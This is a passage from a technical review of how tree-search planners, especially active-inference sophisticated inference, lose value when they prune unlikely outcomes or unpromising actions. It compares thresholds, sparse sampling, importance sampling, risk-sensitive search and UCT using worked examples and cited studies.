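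The documentation describes each threshold as the minimum probability needed to expand a branch. Like the original description, this more naturally means the probability of a single step, but it could also mean the product of the step probabilities along the path so far.

### When the full search is optimal

Da Costa and colleagues prove that if the agent skips no branches of the tree, sophisticated inference is Bellman-optimal over any finite horizon, meaning that it chooses the actions that collect the most expected reward. The standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, has this guarantee only for a horizon of one step.

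To state the result, they turn rewards into preferences. Each state s gets a preferred probability proportional to exp(k × R(s)), where R(s) is its reward and k is a positive number. When the agent can see the state, the expected free energy of a sequence of actions is then, apart from a constant,

G = −k × expected total reward − entropy of the future states

As k grows, the first term outweighs the second. In the limit, the agent maximises reward and uses the entropy only to break ties. Among equally rewarding actions, it chooses the one that leaves the widest range of future states open. When the agent cannot see the state, G also includes ambiguity, which does not grow with k and so also matters only for ties.

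The proof requires that the agent know the true transition probabilities and rewards, that its beliefs about the hidden state be exact, and that k go to infinity. The agent must also assume that it will take the best action at every later step, whereas the original algorithm averages over actions with a softmax. At a finite k, an agent may give up some reward for information. Da Costa and colleagues add that the 2020 scheme does not generally infer states exactly, so its results will depend on how good its approximations are.

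The theorem's recursion includes every action and every outcome, so its guarantee does not cover a search that prunes with thresholds. Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) warn in a footnote to *Sophisticated Learning* that a pruned search may miss preferred observations deeper in the tree.

### A comparison with Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning

Hodson and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons between sophisticated inference and another planner. Their simulated animal lives on a 10×10 grid and has to find food, water and a place to sleep before the timer for any of them runs out, which takes 20 to 25 steps. The locations of these resources depend on the season, which has a 5 percent chance of changing at each step. The animal cannot see the season but can find out what it is by visiting a hill in the middle of the grid. It knows how the seasons change but has to learn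 where the resources are in each one.

The main competing algorithm was Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning. An agent using it treats its uncertainty about the model as part of the state, and its plans account for how future experience will change its estimates. It seeks information only when it expects doing so to lead to more reward. Some versions also received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Hodson and colleagues added their own algorithm, sophisticated learning, which extends sophisticated inference by simulating how each possible observation would change the agent's model. All the agents looked nine steps ahead, and each algorithm was tested in up to 2,000 runs of 120 trials.

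| Algorithm | Steps survived, trials 1–20 | Steps survived at trial 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated inference | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| Bayes-adaptive with bonus | 24.9 | 27.6 |
| Sophisticated learning | 27.4 | 40.8 |

Sophisticated inference did slightly worse than the plain Bayes-adaptive agent at first, probably because its trips to the hill used up time before it knew enough to benefit from them. By trial 40 it survived 24 percent longer. Adding an exploration bonus to the Bayes-adaptive agent made that agent worse, because the bonus treated the hill as no more informative than any other unvisited square.

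When the animal knew the whole environment from the start, reinforcement learning instead did better than sophisticated inference. Hodson and colleagues suggest that the sophisticated inference agent went to the hill more often than was useful because it valued information. This fits the theorem, which guarantees maximum reward only when preferences completely outweigh information.

The results provide little evidence about the thresholds, because both algorithms used the same tree search with pruning. The environment was also designed to show the strengths of sophisticated learning, so the ranking may not hold in other environments.

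The planner can also save time by storing the value of a situation and reusing it when the situation comes up again. This shortcut did shorten the animal's survival at horizons of five or more, because some of the stored values were inaccurate. At a horizon of five, searching without stored values took about 28 times as much computation.

Anyone reproducing such results should check the threshold. Hodson and colleagues give the original value as 0.16, but 1/16 is 0.0625. A threshold of 0.16 would cut considerably more. In the T-maze at a precision of 1, for example, it would remove both arms, while a threshold of 1/16 would keep them.

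### Doing without thresholds, or without a tree

Other active inference planners use a different rule to decide where to search. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that grows the tree one node at a time, using the UCT rule from the earlier RockSample experiment. The rule favours branches that have scored well, but it also gives each branch a bonus that grows the longer the planner goes without exploring it. A low early score therefore delays the search of an action, whereas a threshold rules the action out permanently. Memory use grows with the number of expansions, not with the number of possible plans.

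Two papers from 2026 question whether the tree is necessary. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) begin by observing that active inference agents perceive by minimising variational free energy, which measures how well an approximate belief fits the model and the data, but usually plan by a different method, such as running a tree search or scoring a list of action sequences.

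The paper shows that the first method can do both jobs if the model includes extra terms called epistemic priors. One makes plans more probable when they keep many future states open, another favours states with predictable observations, and a third favours observations that would teach the agent about its model. With these terms, the variational free energy equals the expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a cost for departing from its original model. Minimising it leads the agent to seek information without a separate search procedure. Nuijten and colleagues tested the method on a T-maze, on a maze with random transitions, and on a standard benchmark in which an agent has to find a key and open a door. The key-and-door benchmark was too large for existing active inference methods that store their models as tables.

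*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) argues that sophisticated inference succeeds because it can plan different actions for different outcomes, and that a tree is only one way to represent such a plan. An agent can instead compute a joint probability distribution over future states and actions, then use it to calculate how likely each action is in each state.

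Their test, the Reactivity Maze, has five positions in a ring, with the goal at one of two of them. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.33 or try for the goal, for a reward of 1 if it gets there and −1 if it ends up elsewhere on the ring. Visiting a cue reveals the goal but then moves the agent to a random position. A fixed sequence of moves after the cue would reach the goal only one time in five, for an average reward of −0.6, so an agent that plans this way has no reason to visit the cue. An agent that can choose its last move according to where it lands can reach the goal every time.

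An agent using sophisticated inference solved the maze, and so did one using the joint distribution with epistemic priors. When Nuijten and de Vries removed the priors, the second agent did not look for the cue. When they kept the priors but made future actions independent of future states, it could not reliably use what it learned.

The version they tested stores action probabilities for each time step, state and possible goal, instead of for each path through a tree, so it has no branches to cut, like the dynamic programming described in the first section. This is practical because the only hidden fact is which of two positions is the goal. If the agent could hold many beliefs about many hidden facts, the method would need a much larger table or a coarser approximation, and the approximation could introduce errors.

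## What is lost when unlikely outcomes are discarded

An agent that skips unlikely outcomes must still account for their probability, most simply by rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This treats the skipped outcomes as if they were worth the same, on average, as the ones the agent searched. If the skipped outcomes are worth much less, the agent overrates the action.

### From one node to the whole tree

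Suppose the agent drops outcomes with a total probability of δ. Let K be the average value of the outcomes it keeps and D the average value of those it drops. The true average is (1 − δ)K + δD, but after rescaling the agent uses K, so

error = K − [(1 − δ)K + δD] = δ × (K − D)

K and D can't differ by more than the range of possible values, so the error is at most δ times that range. Exact pruning relies on the same product but cuts only after checking that the product is small enough, whereas pruning by a probability threshold skips this check.

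Discarding unlikely outcomes makes an agent too bold when those outcomes are disasters and too timid when they are windfalls. For example, a prospector who ignored every outcome with a probability below 1/16 might never dig for gold.

Errors from different levels of the tree add up. Let e(d) be the largest possible error in the value of a belief with d steps left, and suppose the agent drops a probability of δ under every action. One level up, the agent makes a new error on the dropped part and carries over the old error on the rest:

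e(d) ≤ γ × [δ × range + (1 − δ) × e(d − 1)]

If the leaf values are exact, the error at the root never exceeds

γδ × range ÷ (1 − γ(1 − δ))

In the earlier example with γ = 0.99 and values from 0 to 100, dropping 5 percent of the probability at every step can put the root value off by 83, and dropping 1 percent can put it off by about 50. To keep the error below 1, the agent can drop only about 1 part in 10,000 per step. These are worst cases, in which the dropped outcomes differ as much as possible from the kept ones at every step. If the average values of the dropped and kept outcomes never differ by more than 1, dropping 5 percent causes an error of at most about 5.

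### A threshold does not limit the total

These bounds depend on the total probability the agent drops, but the threshold applies to each outcome separately. If an action has 20 equally likely outcomes, each has a probability of 1/20, below the threshold of 1/16, so the agent drops them all and has nothing left to rescale. With 16 outcomes, it always keeps at least one, but it can drop almost 15/16 of the probability if one outcome is just above the threshold and the other 15 are just below it. The threshold tightly limits the total dropped only when there are very few outcomes, such as two, where the agent drops less than 1/16.

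Which outcomes the agent drops also depends on how finely its model divides them. A 10 percent chance of a crash passes the threshold, but if the model distinguishes crashes on the left from crashes on the right, at 5 percent each, the agent drops both. Adding sensors can have the same effect. Five independent sensors, each with two equally likely readings, produce 32 combinations with a probability of 1/32 each, so an agent that treats every combination as a separate outcome drops them all.

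An agent can directly limit the total probability it discards by sorting outcomes by probability and keeping the most likely ones until they cover, say, 99 percent. It would then keep all twenty of the equally likely outcomes, which would make the search much larger. But this rule also ignores payoffs. With a target of 95 percent, it would drop Risky's bad result, just as the 1/16 threshold does.

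### Single steps or whole paths

A threshold on the probability of a whole path acts as a depth limit. In the earlier example with 50/50 outcomes, the limit is four steps. If one outcome has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely path reaches 26 steps, and at 0.99 it reaches 275. The agent therefore looks far ahead where the world is predictable. Where outcomes are very uncertain, it looks only a few steps ahead and then depends on its leaf values, as it would with any other depth limit.

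A probability threshold applied to each step doesn't limit depth, but it can favour the wrong paths. For example, a threshold between 0.06 and 0.07 would let the agent search a sequence of four outcomes that each have a probability of 0.07, even though the full sequence happens only about once in 42,000 attempts. The agent would skip a single outcome with a probability of 0.06.

### What to put in place of a cut branch

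In the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem, the 1/16 threshold removes Risky's bad result and the bad news from Inspect, since each has probability 0.05. The agent could give every cut branch a fixed value, such as zero or a large penalty, instead of rescaling. The table uses −512 because pymdp assigns a penalty of 512 to pruned branches. Here the agent multiplies that penalty by the outcome's probability.

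| Treatment of the cut branch | Safe | Risky | Inspect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1 | −40.5 | 8.55 | Inspect |
| Rescale the rest | 1 | 10 | 9 | Risky |
| Value it at 0 | 1 | 9.5 | 8.5 | Risky |
| Value it at −512 | 1 | −16.1 | −17.1 | Safe |

Rescaling makes Risky look like a guaranteed 10, so the agent takes it and does 49.05 worse than it would have with Inspect. With the penalty, the agent rightly avoids Risky but is overcautious and also avoids Inspect, which leaves it 7.55 worse off.

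No other fixed value makes the agent pick Inspect either. Risky and Inspect have the same chance of leading to a payoff of 10 and lose the same probability to pruning, so Inspect always comes out lower by the 1 point that inspecting subtracts. The agent picks Risky if the fixed value is above −170 and Safe if it is below.

The two cut branches need different values because an agent that gets bad news from Inspect can still take Safe. Rough estimates are enough. If the agent values the situation after bad news at 1, it will choose Inspect whenever it values Risky's bad result below −19. So it helps to estimate an unlikely outcome's value and stop searching there, instead of deleting the branch.

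Sophisticated inference does part of this. It scores an action's immediate outcomes before dropping any, so it would count a loss of 1000 that came with an unlikely outcome. But in the variant from the section on depth limits, Risky yields 10 immediately and the loss of 1010 comes one step later. If a warning with a probability of 0.05 precedes the loss, the agent drops the branch after the warning and never counts the loss.

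Learned estimates can stand in for branches the planner doesn't search, but they can be wrong in just the cases that matter. *HyPlan* (2025) describes a driving planner that stops searching below a belief when a trained neural network estimates that belief's value with high confidence. According to the paper, the network may assign a high value, with high confidence, to a branch in which the car later crashes even if it brakes continuously.

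### Taking the same risk again and again

Replanning makes up for some missing branches. Once an outcome has happened, its probability is 1, and the agent can search from there. After bad news from Inspect, the agent would see that Safe is the best action even if it had never planned for bad news. But it can't change the action that led to the outcome, so replanning doesn't help when the missing branch mattered because it affected that action's value.

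Searching again doesn't correct the mistake if every search prunes the same outcome. Suppose the agent faces the same three actions 20 times, with a new hidden state each time, and only Risky's bad result ends the run early. Every search prunes the bad result, so the agent always picks Risky. The probability of at least one bad result in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. On average, the agent loses about 520 over the run, whereas it would earn 171 by inspecting every time.

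More experience wouldn't help this agent, because its model already contains the correct probability, 5 percent. A long run of good results wouldn't seem surprising either.

### Sparse sampling

The sparse sampling algorithm of Kearns and colleagues also leaves out most outcomes, but it chooses them at random. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. To choose an action, the agent does the following:

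1. For each action, it draws C next states from the simulator.
2. It estimates the value of each of those states by the same procedure with one step fewer to go, and uses zero when it reaches depth H.
3. It averages the C estimates, multiplies by γ and adds the immediate reward to get the value of the action.
4. It takes the action with the highest value.

An outcome with a probability of 0.05 makes up about 5 percent of the samples, so on average it counts for the right amount.

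Kearns and colleagues prove that, for any ε, the agent can choose C and H so that, from every state, its policy is worth at most ε less than the best policy. Neither C nor H depends on the number of states. A small sample may represent an action's possible next states very poorly, but the agent needs only the average value of the next state, and the accuracy of that average depends on the number of samples and the range of values.

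The proof tracks the error up the tree much as the calculation above does. If each average is off by at most λ because of sampling, then the error α with n + 1 steps left is

α(n + 1) = γ × (λ + α(n))

The total error from sampling never exceeds λ/(1 − γ). The agent can reduce λ by drawing more samples, but extra computing time does not reduce the error from a fixed probability threshold.

Planning this way takes on the order of (kC)^H simulator calls for k actions, which is exponential in the depth H. The values of C and H needed for the guarantee are also far too large to use directly. With three actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the paper's formulas require a depth of 79 and about 56 billion samples for each action at each node to get within 1 of the best policy. People therefore have to choose C and H to fit the time they have. Kearns and colleagues suggest drawing fewer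 samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors matter less. Multiplying C by γ² at each level reduces the running time to its square root and adds little error.

Random sampling also works better with replanning, because each search draws new samples. In the repeated version of the running example, an agent that draws 20 samples per action misses the bad result in 36 percent of its searches and takes Risky each time. Its chance of disaster over 20 decisions is about 30 percent, compared with 64 percent for the agent that uses a threshold. With 100 samples per action, the chance of disaster falls to 0.6 percent.

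Rarer events require more samples. A sample of 100 misses an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 about 90 percent of the time, and it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the event at least once. Suppose the event reduces the return by 100,000, which lowers the action's expected value by 100. With 100 samples, about nine searches in ten would miss this loss, and most of the others would include it once and overstate its effect tenfold. The theorem covers this case, since the required C grows with the square of the range of values, but an agent with a fixed budget doesn't get its guarantee.

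### Sampling rare dangers on purpose

Importance sampling draws rare but important events more often than they occur, then gives each sample less weight to compensate. If an event has probability p and the agent samples it with probability q, each sample has weight p/q.

In the running example, the agent could draw good and bad results equally often. Each good result would then have a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each bad one a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The average is still correct, since 0.5 × 1.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (−1000) = −40.5. But the chance that 20 samples contain no bad result falls from 36 percent to about one in a million.

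Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, added importance sampling to DESPOT, a planner that searches a tree built from sampled scenarios. In one test, they changed the tiger problem so that the tiger is behind the right-hand door only 1 percent of the time, but opening that door when it is there carries a penalty of 10,000. Their planner puts the tiger on the right in 60 percent of its scenarios. With 500 scenarios and one second of planning per step, its average reward was 3.70, compared with −2.20 for ordinary DESPOT. It was close to optimal with only 32 scenarios, a level ordinary DESPOT didn't reach even with 500.

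In a second test, a robot searches a 10×10 field for landmines. Each square has a 5 percent chance of containing a mine, and stepping on one carries a penalty of 1,000 and ends the task. Importance sampling raised the average result from −11.09 to −3.45, mainly because the robot set off fewer mines. On RockSample, which has no rare disasters, the two planners did about equally well.

It is hard to know which events to oversample. Luo and colleagues show that, for a given policy, the agent should sample a state in proportion to its probability multiplied by √(mean² + variance), where the mean and variance are those of the total reward from that state. They estimate both from 50,000 simulated runs of ordinary DESPOT, grouping states by a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest mine. These runs use the natural probabilities, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance per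 run would be absent from 95 percent of sets of 50,000 runs. Nothing in the data would then lead the method to oversample that event, unless the features grouped it with more common dangers.

Oversampling can also go wrong over many steps because the weights multiply. If the agent halves the sampling probability of an ordinary outcome at every step, a path of ten ordinary outcomes has a weight of 1,024. The error bound of Luo and colleagues grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

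Recent driving planners use related ideas. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) searches a belief tree for a sequence of actions, then refines the car's path using sampled scenarios. It finds road users whose predicted paths cross the car's, samples their hazardous intentions more often, and reweights the results. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) deals with traffic hidden from the car's view. Its planner puts both the most likely outcomes and a deliberately conservative set in the tree, so the car always has a fallback plan. A danger isn't excluded from the conservative set just because it's unlikely, though someone still has to decide what belongs there.

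### Changing the goal: risk-sensitive search

An agent that maximises expected reward will avoid Risky as long as its search includes the bad result. Some researchers want more protection. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that standard planners, which maximise expected reward, are hard to apply where safety violations are rare but catastrophic. One response is to change what the agent maximises.

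A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes up to a chosen fraction τ. With τ = 5 percent, Risky is worth −1000 and Safe is worth 1. Inspect is worth 0, because in the worst 5 percent of cases the agent loses 1 by inspecting, gets bad news, and then takes Safe. The agent therefore picks Safe, giving up 7.55 on average to avoid possibly ending up 1 worse off. With τ = 25 percent, Inspect is worth 7.2 and the agent picks it. The agent switches from Safe to Inspect at about τ = 5.6 percent, so a small change in τ can make a large difference to the average outcome.

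*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents two tree planners, CATSO and PATSO, that choose actions by CVaR. Ordinary tree planners such as UCT store an average for each action, which hides how bad the worst results are. CATSO stores a distribution on a grid of values, and PATSO stores a set of weighted sample values. The table compares the average number of catastrophes in 200 test runs for these two planners and three planners based on averages.

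| Problem | Catastrophe | Planners based on averages | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure | Failing to get the treasure | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarded Maze | Severe penalty from a guard | 60–62 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Betting Game | Bankruptcy | 21–23 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Risky Shortcut | Falling off a cliff | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | Largest travel cost on a risky road | 2.8–3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

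A planner can avoid more catastrophes without making better decisions. In Risky Treasure, the safe option gives a reward of 2, while going for the treasure gives 500 with a probability of 0.4 and −10 otherwise, an average of 194. The risk-sensitive planners gave up an average of 192 to avoid a possible loss of 10, though most people would take that gamble. The case for caution is stronger in Risky Shortcut, where wind can blow the agent off a cliff.

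The experiments also provide little evidence about very rare events, which a planner cannot take into account until it has sampled them, whatever it maximises. The wind in Risky Shortcut has a 2 percent chance of moving the agent, and the largest cost on a highway in Autonomous Vehicle has a probability of 0.4. With 10,000 to 100,000 simulations per search, any of these planners would sample such events many times.

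CVaR makes that requirement more demanding, because the estimate depends on only a small part of the sample. With 100 samples and a risk level of 5 percent, each estimate uses only the worst five. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts sparse sampling to agents that can't see the state, applying CVaR at every step. It proves error bounds that depend on the risk level, the branching and the horizon. In tests, its planners had less severe bad outcomes than risk-neutral ones. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) aims to reduce computation by planning with a model that is faster to evaluate, while keeping guarantees about performance under the original model.

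### Setting a limit on risk

An agent can keep expected reward as its objective and add a limit on risk. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) distinguishes these constrained problems, in which the limit usually applies to a separate cost, from problems in which risk is part of the objective.

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, limit the CVaR of the cost, which is the average cost over a chosen fraction of worst cases. Their planner raises the penalty on risky actions while its CVaR estimate exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. They prove that if the estimate is within the limit and the search has visited each node often enough, the true CVaR is very likely to be at most the limit plus a margin ε. The required number of visits is proportional to 1/(fraction² × ε²). For 95 percent confidence, one type of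 cost between 0 and 1 per step, and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives about 590,000 visits per node for the worst 5 percent of cases and 15 million for the worst 1 percent.

A second version adds a safety margin to each cost estimate and shrinks that margin as visits to the state increase. Unlike a probability threshold, this makes the agent more careful about parts of the tree it has seldom explored. Zhang and colleagues report that both versions controlled tail risk better than earlier methods in simulations.

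A chance constraint limits the probability of failure directly. A limit of 1 percent would rule out Risky however large its good payoff. *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) applies one to an agent that collects rewards on a trip and must reach the end before its travel budget runs out. While searching, the planner multiplies each move's estimated reward by its probability of not failing. This gives failure a value of zero, so Risky would score 9.5. The agent therefore depends on the constraint to avoid ruinous moves.

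The limit on risk has to cover the whole run. An agent that accepts a 5 percent risk of disaster at each of 20 decisions has a 64 percent chance of disaster overall. To keep the total at 5 percent, it can accept only about 0.26 percent each time. *Threshold UCT* (2024) updates the remaining risk allowance after every decision. It also tracks, during the search, how much reward the agent could gain by accepting more risk, so that the agent isn't more cautious than the limit requires.

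Methods that adjust a penalty may satisfy the limit only after a very long search. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) avoids this by deleting an action as soon as the search samples a belief that violates the safety condition. The planner then removes the action's contribution from the values and visit counts above it, so that the discarded branch no longer influences the choice at the root. The tree therefore contains only actions that look safe, even if the agent must stop searching early. But the safety check covers only sampled beliefs, so an action stays in the tree if the search has not yet sampled its one dangerous outcome.

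## What is lost when unpromising actions are discarded

The model supplies an outcome's probability before the agent searches beneath that outcome. An action's value is harder to know in advance, because much of it may come from what the action makes possible later. A planner that discards actions to save computation has to rely on a shallow estimate of their value, and a discarded action never gets the deeper search that might have corrected its estimate.

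The argument for the action threshold in sophisticated inference was that an agent need only evaluate paths it has a real chance of following. That chance depends on what a full search would show, but the algorithm applies the threshold to the probability it has computed so far.

### When Inspect falls below the threshold

Suppose an agent in the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem scores its actions by payoffs alone. After one step, Safe is worth 1, Inspect −1 and Risky −40.5. Risky's share of the softmax is negligible, so the earlier rule for two actions applies. Inspect is worth 2 less than Safe, so its probability falls below the pruning threshold of 1/16 when the precision β is above (ln 15) ÷ 2, or about 1.35. At a precision of 1, Inspect has a probability of 0.12, so the agent keeps it. Searching one step further shows that Inspect is worth 8.55, which raises its probability to 0.9995. At a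 precision of 2, Inspect starts at 0.018, so the agent drops it and takes Safe, although a full search would have made Inspect almost certain.

Counting information gain helps only a little. It adds 0.20 to Inspect's score, which raises the critical precision from 1.35 to 1.50.

At a precision of 1, the threshold removes Inspect if it costs more than 1.71, although Inspect is the best action at any cost up to 8.55. Lowering the precision would keep Inspect in the search, but if the same precision is used for the final choice, the agent would also be more likely to take worse actions.

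An exact method would not discard Inspect, because Inspect could be worth as much as −1 + 10 = 9, which is more than Safe's 1. The agent would have to keep searching.

As with pruned outcomes, every new search repeats the same cut. Over 20 rounds, the agent would earn 20 by always taking Safe, but an average of 171 by inspecting. It may never discover this loss, because it doesn't see what inspecting would have gained, whereas an agent that ignores a possible disaster will eventually suffer one.

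### When every action falls below the threshold

The threshold can also remove good actions when there are too many of them. If 17 actions look equally good, each has a probability of 1/17, which is below the threshold of 1/16, so the agent drops them all. The search then ends after one step, whatever the planning horizon. The same would happen in a chess position with 36 equally promising moves.

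A clear favourite survives, but the lead it needs grows with the number of alternatives. If one action looks better than 99 others that are tied, it needs a lead of at least ln 6.6 ÷ β to reach a probability of 1/16, which is about 1.9 when the precision β is 1.

Comparing each action with the best one avoids this problem. The agent could keep every action that is at least 1/16 as probable as the most probable one, which at a precision of 1 means every action within 2.8 of the best score. Actions tied for the best score would all be kept, however many there were. But the search could become very large, and the rule would still drop Inspect at a precision of 2.

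### Preferences that reward progress

*On efficient computation in active inference* is the source of Hodson and colleagues' warning that pruning may hide preferred outcomes. It adds that pruning depends on how the agent's preferences are set up. In its example, an agent has to cross a grid to a goal eight steps away. If the agent prefers squares more the closer they are to the goal, it can find its way by planning four steps ahead, but if it prefers only the goal, it has to plan all eight steps to find the best first move.

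If an agent has preferences only about the goal, every action gets the same score until the goal comes within reach. With four actions, each has a probability of 1/4, so the threshold removes none of them. The agent then has to consider 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences, even if every action has only one possible outcome. With more than 16 actions, the threshold would remove all of them at the first step and end the search.

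Graded preferences break these ties, but they help only if they favor moves that lead to the target. In the shock maze of Friston and colleagues, the shortest route to the target first led away from it. At a precision of 1, an agent drops any move that looks at least 2.8 worse than the best alternative, even if that move is the only way around a wall. Writing preferences that never mislead the agent in this way requires already knowing a good deal about the solution.

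The paper also tries to have the agent learn graded preferences from experience. After each step, the agent adjusts the desirability c of its latest observation o towards the desirability of the next observation o′, scaled up or down by the reward r:

c(o) ← (1 − η) × c(o) + η × exp(r) × c(o′)

The learning rate η falls over time. Desirability spreads back from the goal over many attempts, until the agent can navigate by looking only one step ahead. The learned preferences thus serve as a leaf value. In the paper's simulations, this agent improved with practice but performed worse than one that used another method to plan many steps ahead.

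### Planning backwards from the goal

That other method applies the dynamic programming described in the first section to expected free energy. The agent works backward from a fixed final time step. In each state, it converts the actions' scores into probabilities with a softmax, then uses the average score under those probabilities to score actions at the previous step.

The agent never has to judge an action before it knows what follows, so the circularity disappears. A goal eight steps away affects the choice of first action after eight rounds, even if the squares on the way have no value of their own.

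The paper compares the costs for problems in which the agent can see the state. With 100 states, 8 actions and 15 steps, its formulas give:

| Method | Formula | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring fixed sequences | states × actions^steps | 3.5 × 10^15 |
| Sophisticated inference without pruning | (states × actions)^steps | 3.5 × 10^43 |
| Planning backwards | states × actions × steps | 12,000 |

As in the count for the 8×8 grid, the figure for sophisticated inference includes every state as a possible result of every action. The backward figure is the number of entries in the table. Each entry may require an average over 100 next states, so the work could reach 1.2 million operations, which is still far fewer than sophisticated inference needs.

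The backward planner was tested on grid mazes, some with 25 percent noise in both the agent's moves and its observations. With a horizon of 80 steps, it did about as well as Dyna-Q, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model and plans with it. It did better than Dyna-Q when the goal moved every ten episodes, partly because an active inference agent stores its goal separately and can replace it without relearning anything else.

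Unlike forward search, planning backwards requires the agent to list every state and spend time on states it will never visit. Its table also has entries for states or observations, but not for beliefs. In the tiger problem, the agent has to remember how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other, and a table indexed by the latest sound can't store that count. Adding a row for every possible belief would bring back the explosion that the method avoids.

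### The Occam window

Active inference researchers call the relative cut mentioned earlier an "Occam window". It abandons a fixed sequence of actions once its running total becomes much worse than the best one so far. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) bases the rule on evidence that people abandon a line of thought when it runs into a large loss.

The window depends on the gap to the best plan, so the number of plans doesn't matter. But like the threshold, it can discard an action whose early estimate is well below its full value. In the running example, a window of 3 applied to first actions would keep Inspect, which trails Safe by 2. If inspecting reduced the payoff by 5 instead of 1, Inspect would trail by 6 and the agent would drop it, although its full value would be 4.55.

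An agent can safely discard a partly evaluated plan once its total exceeds that of a fully evaluated one, provided that all plans have the same length, outcomes are discrete, and the total includes only risk and ambiguity. Neither term is ever negative under these conditions, so evaluating more steps can't lower the total. If both plans are only partly evaluated, the one with the higher total may still turn out better, because its remaining steps may add less. Discarding is also unsafe if the total includes a bonus for novelty, because the bonus can lower it.

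Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the window isn't enough for very deep trees. It removes branches, but the number of remaining sequences usually still grows exponentially with depth. With 8 actions and 15 steps, there are 35 trillion sequences. If the window removed half the actions at every step, about a billion would remain. To get below a million, the agent would have to keep no more than about 2.5 actions per step on average, and at 30 steps the same rate of pruning would leave almost 900 billion.

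They suggest adding hierarchical planning, in which a higher level of the model makes slow, long-term choices and a lower level works out the short sequences of actions that carry them out. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (Rangarajan and Rao, 2026) shows how an agent can learn such levels. In one example, the agent groups the squares of a 9×9 grid into five rooms, based on which squares it tends to reach from which others. It then learns routes between rooms and treats each route as a single action. Sixteen moves with four options each make 4.3 billion possible sequences, but a path that never returns to a room requires at most four choices of the next room.

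Hierarchical planning also discards some plans. An agent that plans only moves from one room to the next won't consider turning back halfway across a room, unless the lower level of the hierarchy can change the plan.

### Starving an action without deleting it

Monte Carlo tree search takes a softer approach by giving unpromising actions less attention. *Learning to Play* contrasts it with searches of fixed depth and width, which spend as much effort on hopeless branches as on good ones. Starting with only the root, the planner repeats four steps:

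1. It follows the tree down from the root, choosing an action at each node, until it reaches a situation that isn't in the tree yet.
2. It adds that situation as a new node.
3. It simulates one run from there to the end, often with random actions.
4. It uses the result to update the average score and the number of visits for every action on the path.

UCT, the best-known version, chooses actions in the first step by an upper-confidence rule. Maisto and colleagues give the form used when the agent plans over beliefs. The planner takes the action with the highest value of

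average result of the action + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the planner has tried this action there, and c sets how much the planner explores. The second term gives neglected actions a bonus that grows as N rises and n stays the same.

In the running example, the first simulations of Inspect may give poor results because a random continuation often takes Risky after bad news. Suppose that after 100 simulations the planner has tried Safe 90 times with an average of 1, Inspect 5 times with an average of −20, and Risky 5 times with an even lower average. With c = 20, Safe scores 5.5 and Inspect −0.8, so the planner keeps choosing Safe. But Inspect's bonus keeps growing, and after about 700 simulations the planner returns to it. With repeated visits, the tree beneath Inspect grows, the planner learns to take Safe after bad news, and Inspect's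 average rises towards 8.55.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, note that UCT's values converge to the correct ones, even though UCT averages results instead of taking the best. The average approaches the best action's value because nearly all visits eventually go to that action.

UCT may need a very large number of simulations before it finds a good result behind an action that looks bad. Its exploration bonus contains a logarithm, so after N simulations an action that trails by a gap Δ has had only about c² × ln N ÷ Δ² visits. If the gap equals c, that is 14 visits in a million simulations. It needs far more simulations when the good result lies behind two bad-looking actions in a row. If both trail by c, the planner has to visit the first about e^10, or 22,000, times to visit the second 10 times. That takes about e^22,000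 simulations if the averages don't improve in the meantime. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) calls this kind of growth in UCT's known worst case "(super-)exponential".

Some versions use a learned guess about which actions are good to direct the search. Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, train a "habitual" network to imitate the planner's past choices. The exploration bonus for an action is then

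c × (the network's probability for the action) ÷ (1 + n)

The bonus depends on the probability the network gives each action, which concentrates the search on familiar actions. It doesn't grow while the planner ignores an action, so an action with almost no probability keeps a bonus close to zero. A habit formed when an action was useless could therefore lead the planner to overlook that action after circumstances change. The planner samples actions from a softmax of the scores, so every action keeps some chance of being picked, though it may be tiny.

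### Search traps

UCT can also try an opponent's action too few times. In a two-player game, the planner has to find the opponent's best reply, and that reply may look poor at first.

Ramanujan and colleagues used search traps to study what is lost when unpromising actions are discarded. A search trap is the position after a move that gives the opponent a forced win. Its level is the number of moves the win takes, counting both sides' moves. Before the move into a level-5 trap, an exhaustive search can detect the trap by looking six moves ahead.

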